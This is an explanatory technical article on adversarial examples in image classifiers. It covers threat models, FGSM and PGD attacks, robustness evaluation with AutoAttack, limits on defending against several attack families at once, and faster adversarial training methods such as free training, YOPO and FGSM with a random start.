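# Faster adversarial training and automated search for defences against many kinds of attack

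## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and its cost

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, often with a change too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. This works, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training. Researchers have tried to get around these limits by reducing the computation, updating models instead of retraining them, training against many attacks at once, and using search algorithms to design defences.

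Most of the experiments use image classifiers. The usual datasets are CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs in a thousand classes.

### One altered photograph

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still uses it as an illustration. The technique for making it comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet pictures. They changed GoogLeNet's answer without visibly changing the picture by shifting every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

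Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its $n$ input values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). With weights averaging 0.01 in size and a change of 0.031 per value, the sum increases by about 0.95, although each value contributes only about 0.0003. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave nearly linearly because that makes them easier to train.

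### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model: a statement of which changes to the input the attacker may make, and how large they may be. The standard threat models limit the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the difference between the altered and the original input, by one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

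The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets each value change by up to 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale. For $\ell_1$, *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) follows earlier work in using a limit of 12.

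These limits permit different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times its limit, and an $\ell_1$ total of about 96, eight times its limit. Changing one value by half the brightness range satisfies the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ limits but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so a defence built for one does not necessarily work against the others.

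The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, including its weights. Even so, Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker may also warp or recolour a picture.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training in the form that most later work has kept:

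$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal D$, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\mathcal S$ the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

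The formula is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss on an input guarantees that no perturbation in $\mathcal S$ fools the model on that input. The guarantee covers only $\mathcal S$, though, and it requires finding the worst case, which is infeasible for networks of useful size. In practice, the defender runs an attack, uses the perturbation it returns to approximate the worst case, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed input.

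Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this way of lowering a maximum if the function is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. They relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training. They also found that network size matters a good deal. Small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every input to the same class, even where ordinary training of the same network succeeded. This is one reason to search for better architectures.

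### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest approximation to the inner problem in common use:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then runs a backward pass to get the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, adding $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value with a positive slope and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every one with a negative slope. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to produce the best possible attack. A single step is optimal only if the loss rises linearly all the way to the edge of the allowed region.

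On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. They then trained on an even mixture of clean and FGSM inputs, generating new examples against the current weights as training went on, and the error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed at 86% to 90%. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so training on them gives almost no protection against coordinated changes.

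Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with several short ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The usual attack begins at a random point in the allowed region. At each step it computes a new gradient, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$, and applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any point that has left the region back into it. For $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each component of the perturbation to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose the perturbation of one pixel value is limited to 8 brightness levels, starts at +3 and changes in steps of 2. If the slope stays positive, the perturbation goes to +5, then +7, then +9, which the projection cuts back to +8. If the slope is negative at the next point, the perturbation returns to +6, a correction FGSM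 cannot make because it computes only one gradient.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with exactly those settings and seven steps. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The gap between the last two figures shows how flattering a weak attack can be. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. (Ordinary training gives essentially no protection here: a similar network tested by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, scored 95% on clean pictures and 0% under 20-step PGD.)

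To check whether PGD comes near the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The end points differed, but their losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also tried training against FGSM alone, and at large $\varepsilon$ the network overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no resistance to PGD. Single-step training, though faster, therefore had a poor reputation at first.

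### Counting the passes

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the steps of the attack. Ordinary training needs one pass, forward through the network and back, for each update of the weights. A PGD attack with $K$ steps adds $K$ more passes, because each step needs a new gradient with respect to the picture, which takes about as much computation as a gradient with respect to the weights.

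| Training method | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weight update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-step (FGSM) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Shafahi and colleagues give the same rule, roughly $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, round it to $K$ times and count an epoch (one run through the training data) of single-step training as two ordinary epochs. More hardware only partly solves the problem. The defender can attack many pictures in parallel but has to run the steps on each picture in order, since each step starts where the last one ended.

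The count is a ratio per weight update. Total training time also depends on the size of the network and the number of epochs. Shafahi and colleagues put the slowdown in practice at 3 to 30 times.

### Measuring the protection

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Union accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set, so an input counts as misclassified if any one of those attacks succeeds.

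Suppose a model faces ten pictures and two attacks, A and B. It gets picture 10 wrong even without an attack.

| | Pictures 1–5 | Pictures 6–7 | Pictures 8–9 | Picture 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | right | right | right | wrong | 9 of 10 |
| Attack A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Attack B | right | wrong | right | wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Either attack | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 of 10 |

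Robust accuracy is 70% under attack A and 70% under attack B, so the average is also 70%. But an attacker who can choose between them for each picture succeeds on half the pictures, so union accuracy is 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore takes the worst case for each example before computing any total. If A and B had fooled the same pictures, union accuracy would have been 70%.

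In practice, different attacks can succeed on many of the same inputs. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021) reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained against all three norms, that scored 47.5% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 53.6% under $\ell_1$ and 66.1% under $\ell_2$. Its union accuracy, the share of inputs it classified correctly under all three attacks, was 46.1%, only 1.4 percentage points below its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy.

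Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound. When the attack fails on a picture, a better attack might still succeed, and Croce and colleagues note that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look much stronger than it is. AutoAttack is the field's standard remedy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning for each new model:

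- two versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, each using a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and relies on the model's outputs.

The second loss is included because the gradient of the usual one, cross-entropy, rounds to zero when a model's output scores are very large, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's decisions, but it can restore the gradient and show that the model was never robust.

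RobustBench runs AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to fool the model with, and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. All four work within one threat model, so a good AutoAttack score for $\ell_\infty$ is no evidence of high union accuracy across the three norms. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

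By this measure, robust accuracy has improved considerably from 45.8%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard averaged 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust models' clean accuracy was still 7.6 points lower on average than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a closely related architecture.

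### Automated machine learning and the price of a score

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses search algorithms to make choices that an engineer would otherwise make by hand, such as the layout of a network, the training settings or the training procedure itself. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides the search for network layouts into three parts, a division that also suits other kinds of AutoML. The search space defines the candidates that the algorithm may consider, the search method decides which one to try next, and the third part scores each candidate to guide that decision.

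Scoring candidates usually takes most of the computing time, because the simplest way to score one is to train it fully and test it. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites 27 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) for one early search on CIFAR-10 and 22,400 for another, both with ordinary training. If nearly all of that time goes on training, and each candidate needs as many weight updates as before, adversarial training with 10-step PGD would multiply these figures by about eleven, to roughly 300 and 246,000 GPU-days.

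Testing a model's robustness also takes more compute than measuring its clean accuracy, which needs one forward pass per picture. In Croce and Hein's configuration, the two PGD variants in AutoAttack can together take 1,000 gradient steps on a picture if they fail to make the model misclassify it, and the other two attacks add to that.

Searches therefore rely on proxy evaluation, a quick, approximate test used to rank candidates. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives the example of predicting a candidate's final accuracy from the early part of its training curve. Searches for robustness can also score candidates using fewer attack steps. However, a candidate that defeats a weak attack by accident, for example because its gradients round to zero, gets the same high score as one that is truly robust. An algorithm that picks the highest score from thousands of candidates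 can easily select one of these false positives.

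## Why a new kind of attack calls for new training

Attacks fall into families that alter inputs in different ways, and a model trained to resist one family may have almost no resistance to another. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against $\ell_2$ attacks alone and then attacked it in four ways. The limits below measure different quantities, so they aren't comparable.

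| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.17% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 69.7% |
| ReColor (colour shifts) | 0.06 | 44.94% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 28.41% |
| StAdv (spatial warping) | 0.05 | 2.08% |
| Worst of the four for each picture | – | 1.24% |

A defender who tested only with $\ell_2$ attacks would report 69.7% and miss the results under the other attacks. Some of these upper bounds are looser than others because Dai and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack for the two norms but only 20 steps of StAdv and ReColor. The ReColor figure also seems to vary between training runs. A second network they trained against $\ell_2$ scored 33.69% under ReColor, though its StAdv accuracy was just as poor, at 0.79%.

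Methods for reducing the computation that defence requires all assume that protection against one family of attacks does not carry over freely to others. If it did, a defender would need only one long training run.

### Moving pixels and shifting colours

Norm-bounded attacks add a separate number to each pixel value. StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves pixels instead. For each pixel $i$ of the altered picture, the attacker chooses a small displacement and reads the original picture at the displaced point $(u_i,v_i)$. That point usually lies between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the four pixels $q$ around it:

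$$x'_i=\sum_{q}x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)(1-|v_i-v_q|).$$

Suppose the attacker takes a pixel's value from a point 0.3 of a pixel to its right. The new value is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the right-hand neighbour's. Nothing changes in a patch of plain sky, but a black pixel with a white one on its right goes from 0 to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. Norms are a poor measure of how noticeable such changes are. If a CIFAR-10 picture is black on the left and white on the right, a person would hardly notice it moving sideways by one pixel, yet the move flips a whole column and has an $\ell_2$ length of about 9.8, against a limit of 0.5.

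To keep the warp smooth, StAdv includes a penalty that grows when neighbouring pixels move by different amounts. Xiao and colleagues showed people an original picture and a warped one, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. StAdv succeeded 49.19% of the time against a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, compared with 22.8% for FGSM. Dai and colleagues found a much stronger effect, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the original StAdv trades success against smoothness and has no fixed limit on the warp.

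Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, designed ReColor, in which the attacker applies a single function $f$ to the colour of every pixel:

$$\text{norm-bounded: }(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)\qquad\text{ReColor: }(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

The attacker chooses new colours for a grid of reference colours and interpolates for those in between. No colour may move further than a set limit, and a penalty pushes similar colours to move in similar ways. Two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour, so the attack cannot produce the speckled patterns that $\ell_\infty$ attacks do. The shift can be larger because it preserves edges and shading. When Laidlaw and Feizi worked in ordinary red, green and blue values, they let each value change by 0.1, about three times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. Raising every value by that much gives an $\ell_2$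 length of about 5.5, eleven times the limit in the table.

### When one protection excludes another

Perhaps the $\ell_2$-trained classifier merely lacked the right examples, and a better model could resist everything at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this isn't always possible. Their proof concerns an artificial task with two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

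$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature, $x_0$, matches the label with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve centred a small distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them is informative. For example, with $d=400$ and $\alpha=2$, $\eta$ is 0.1. The sum then averages 40 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

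An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of $2\eta$, here 0.2, can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, which moves each bell curve to where the opposite label's would be. The strong feature can move only from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps its sign. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can apply the whole change to the strong feature and turn 1 into $-1$. Spreading that change over the weak features would shift their sum by only 2. So a classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the $\ell_\infty$ attack but fails under the $\ell_1$ attack, while one that sums the weak features does the reverse.

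No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an input with label $+1$ has a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. After the $\ell_1$ attack, so does an input with label $-1$. The two inputs come from the same distribution and have different correct answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on such inputs, and $q$ the probability that it answers $+1$ on their mirror images, where the strong feature is typical of $-1$ and the weak ones of $+1$. Then

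$$\text{accuracy under }\ell_\infty=\tfrac12(1+p-q),\qquad \text{accuracy under }\ell_1=\tfrac12(1+q-p).$$

These add up to 1 for any $p$ and $q$. Since the attackers might have better attacks, the average of the two robust accuracies is at most 50%, which a classifier could match by always answering $+1$. Union accuracy can't exceed the average, so it is at most 50% too.

The proof assumes that the two attacks, between them, can reverse every useful feature. If neither attack could reverse some third group of features, a classifier could rely on that group. The proof also assumes that the strong and weak features are independent once the label is known, which is hardly true of the pixels in a photograph. The bell curves matter less, because the proof would work with any distribution that the shift moves onto the opposite label's distribution.

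The size of the limits matters greatly. Tramèr and Boneh lowered the $\ell_\infty$ limit by a quarter, to $1.5\eta$, and raised the $\ell_1$ limit to 3. With $\alpha=2$, $p_0\approx0.977$ and at least 200 weak features, they found a classifier with a union accuracy of at least 65%. It uses only the sign of the strong feature and adds the evidence from the weak ones. Using only the sign caps the damage an $\ell_1$ attacker can do by changing the strong feature.

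They also proved a version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and translations. This is closer to StAdv, though it doesn't cover smooth warping or colour shifts. The features form a grid, and the spatial attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. For shifts of up to three pixels, separate classifiers can keep their error below 10% against each attack, but any single classifier has an average error numerically estimated to be at least about 42.5%.

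Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are far simpler than real data, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a much milder conflict between attacks. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 4/255 scored 71.0% under that attack, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose to rotate and shift the picture instead. Training on both kinds of attack raised this second figure, the union accuracy, to 65.7%, about five points below what two separate models suggest is possible. The shortfall for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ together was also about five points. In these experiments, then, networks lacked protection mostly because they had not been trained on the other attack, and only slightly because the attacks conflict.

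### A stronger optimiser, a larger bound or a new family

Researchers use "new attack" for events with quite different consequences. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, help to sort these cases by separating the attack space (the type and size of the allowed changes) from the procedure that searches it.

| What is new | Allowed changes | Earlier robust accuracy | Is new training needed? |
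|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger optimiser | The same | Too high | Only if the corrected figure is unacceptable |
| Larger bound | The old ones and more | Correct for the old bound | If the larger changes matter and the model fails on them |
| New family | Of a different kind | Correct, but only for the old family | Usually, if a test shows little protection |

A stronger optimiser finds failures that the model already had, as AutoAttack did for many published defences. One of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, trained against $\ell_\infty$, scored 78.1% under an $\ell_2$ version of PGD with a limit of 2. The same network's accuracy fell to 11.3% at the same limit when they added other attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

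The cause was in the network's first layer, which had learned to respond strongly only to pixel values above about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so a tiny change to one of them had almost no effect on the output, and PGD had no useful gradient. A large change to a few pixels would still fool the network. A defender who retrains after such a discovery should add the stronger attack to the training. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained with gradient attacks in all three norms learned the same thresholding, and one of them scored 75.7% under $\ell_2$ PGD but 56.0% under the full set of $\ell_2$ attacks.

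With a larger bound, by contrast, the old accuracy is still an upper limit. A model can't be more accurate at 12/255 than at 8/255, because every change allowed before is still allowed, but it has to be tested to find out how far accuracy falls. In the artificial task above, with the $\ell_1$ limit at 3, raising the $\ell_\infty$ limit from $1.5\eta$ to $2\eta$ lowers the best possible union accuracy from at least 65% to 50%, so retraining can't recover the difference.

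Training for larger changes can also weaken protection against other types of attack. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against elastic deformation, a warping attack similar to StAdv. Training at the larger bounds generally improved accuracy under strong elastic attacks and reduced it under every other type of attack they tried.

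New training is most often needed when an attack belongs to a new family, as StAdv did for the $\ell_2$-trained classifier. Ten further epochs on StAdv examples raised the classifier's StAdv accuracy from 2.08% to 54.5% but somewhat lowered its $\ell_2$ accuracy. An attacker can also create a new threat model by combining familiar attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on the CIFAR-10 network that had trained on both $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either type, and fell to 56.0% when the attacker could split the budget between the two on a single picture.

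### How much protection carries over

Some protection does reach families that the defender never trained on. To see how much, one needs to know how an ordinary network does under the same attack, and Laidlaw and Feizi provide that baseline. They started from a trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further against one attack at a time, on batches that were half clean and half attacked:

| Further training against | Unaltered | ReColor | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv |
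|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| ReColor | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| StAdv | 82.7% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 26.2% |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ raised accuracy under ReColor from 3.0% to 50.6%, more than training against ReColor itself did. It also gave some protection against StAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that $\ell_\infty$ attacks and ReColor both change pixels in place, whereas StAdv moves them, which may be why protection carries over less between StAdv and the other two. This doesn't explain why training against ReColor gave so little protection in return, with only 5.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$. Partial protection also doesn't help much against an attacker who combines families. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network was right 2.2% of the time when all three attacks were applied to the same picture.

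It's less clear which attack to train against for the most transferable protection. Kang and colleagues tested five types of attack over a range of sizes and found that $\ell_2$ training gave slightly less protection than $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but more against everything else. Dai and colleagues got a different ordering on CIFAR-10, where their $\ell_\infty$-trained network averaged 48.66% accuracy across twelve attacks and their $\ell_2$-trained network averaged 44.25%. The two studies used different datasets, and Dai and colleagues compared the networks at only one size per attack, which Kang and colleagues warn can mislead.

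How well adversarial training protects against natural changes also depends on the dataset. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that it helped against occlusion (covering part of the picture) on CIFAR-10, but did not protect against unseen natural changes on datasets with finely divided classes, such as models of car.

Two attacks that both warp pictures can give very different results. In the twelve-attack test, the $\ell_2$-trained network scored 45.13% under an elastic attack and 0.79% under StAdv. There is no elastic score for an ordinary network to compare with, so part of the 45.13% may reflect a weak attack rather than protection from training. Either way, knowing that a new attack warps pictures isn't enough to predict how a model will do against it.

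## Making each training run cheaper

The most direct response to a new attack family is to retrain the model with the new attack included. The main objection is the training time, which matters much less if a run takes minutes instead of days. Otherwise, the case for retraining is strong. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, adversarial training was among the few defences that still worked after a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of others. Because the new attack already exists, the defender can also train against it and measure the result instead of having to predict anything. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks gained most of the protection they had lacked against an attack once they had trained on it.

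Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in just over six minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, one card could complete more than 200 runs a day, enough to compare settings, check that a result holds across random seeds, or score candidates in an automated search.

Even with faster training, a defender can't train against an attack before knowing about it, and the model stays exposed in the meantime. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also argues that the usual ways of reducing the computation still require separate adversarial training for each task.

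The compute needed for a training run is roughly the number of passes through the network multiplied by the compute per pass. A defender can therefore use less compute by getting more out of each pass, making fewer passes, or making each pass smaller.

### Free training

A single backward pass can produce two gradients, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the picture. PGD training uses only the picture gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient afterwards. The "free" method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed uses both every time. For each batch, a small group of pictures that the network processes together, the defender does the following:

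1. Run the batch, with its current perturbations, forward and back through the network once, and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move every component of the perturbations by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the picture gradient, and clip the result to the allowed range.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ passes, then go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbations left over from this one.

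So $m$ passes provide $m$ attack steps and $m$ weight updates, whereas seven-step PGD needs eight passes for one weight update. The defender also divides the number of epochs by $m$, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With a budget of 200 epochs and $m=8$, the defender goes through the dataset 25 times, training on each picture eight times in a row.

The attack is slightly out of date, because each perturbation step uses a gradient from just before the latest weight update. The repetition also reduces clean accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

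| Training | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 min |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 min |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 min |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 min |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 min |

With $m=8$, free training matched the robust accuracy of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, object that a defender may need several runs to find a good $m$, which uses up some of the time saved. The best $m$ can differ between datasets. On ImageNet, $m=4$ gave the best robust accuracy, and raising $m$ to 8 lowered robust accuracy by about three points and clean accuracy by about six.

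The ImageNet runs were the more important result at the time. Two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues used four, and in under 50 hours trained a network that reached 43% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255. But at a limit of 4/255, free training reached only 31.9% under a 50-step attack, while two-step PGD training of the same network reached 36.4% and took about 3.5 times as long. Free training of a network three times as deep closed almost all of this gap, and still took about 30% less time than PGD training of the smaller network. The defender then has to run a larger model to classify each picture.

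### YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, started from the observation that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. If $f_0$ is the output of that layer, the chain rule splits the gradient that the attacker needs into two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L=p\cdot\frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta},\qquad p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}.$$

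Computing $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, takes a full pass through the network. The other factor involves only the first layer, so it takes very little compute in a deep network. In the method, YOPO-$m$-$n$, the defender computes $p$ with a full pass, holds it fixed for $n$ attack steps that use only the first layer, and does this $m$ times. Each full pass also gives a weight gradient, and the defender sums these gradients to update the weights once per batch. YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 attack steps with about five full passes, while ten-step PGD training needs eleven full passes for ten attack steps.

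This saving depends on an approximation, because the true $p$ changes with the perturbation and the later steps in each group follow an outdated slope. If the first layer is a plain convolution (a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels), the other factor doesn't change, and the $n$ steps in each group amount to one longer step in a fixed direction. YOPO is then quite close to free training. Zhang and colleagues describe free training as essentially YOPO with $n=1$, except that YOPO updates the weights only after it has finished with a batch.

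They compared the methods on a wide CIFAR-10 network:

| Training | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 min |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 min |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 min |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 min |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 min |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD. The number of passes explains a factor of only about 2.2, so most of the rest probably comes from needing fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO converges faster because every full pass contributes to the weight update. Reducing PGD to three steps worked less well, taking more than twice as long as YOPO-5-3 and scoring almost nine points lower. The number of steps mattered even more on MNIST, where the allowed changes are much larger. Under a 40-step attack, ten-step PGD training reached 77.0%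 accuracy and 40-step training reached 96.6%. YOPO-5-10 reached 96.3% in about a fifth of the time of 40-step training.

The slight lead over free training disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide network with $m=10$ and a larger batch, and got 48.03% robust accuracy. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly saves passes by carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next, so each attack starts from the previous result and needs fewer steps to become strong.

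### FGSM with a random start

Plain FGSM training had failed against PGD in Mądry and colleagues' tests, yet free training takes full-sized FGSM steps and works. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference, because free training begins from leftover perturbations and FGSM begins from zero. Their method uses one attack step from a random start:

1. Choose each component of the perturbation at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
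2. Compute one gradient at that point and move each component by $1.25\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip the result to the allowed range and update the weights on the perturbed picture.

This takes two passes per weight update, the same as plain FGSM. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, so the step is 10, and one component starts at +3. If the slope is positive, the component goes to +13 and the clipping cuts it back to +8. If the slope is negative, it ends at −7. Plain FGSM can only produce +8 or −8. The choice of start and step size turned out to be decisive on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255:

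| Start | Step size | Unaltered | 50-step PGD, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 crosses the whole allowed range, so every component ends at one edge or the other, wherever it starts. Wong and colleagues concluded that the network has to train on perturbations throughout the range. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this and argues that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, since a single gradient predicts the loss better over short distances. The table fits both explanations, because perturbations at the edges are also the longest.

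The two zeros are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with single-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. A random start doesn't always prevent it. With a limit of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% robust accuracy for random-start FGSM and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Researchers are still developing single-step methods to solve the problem, such as *SORA* (2026).

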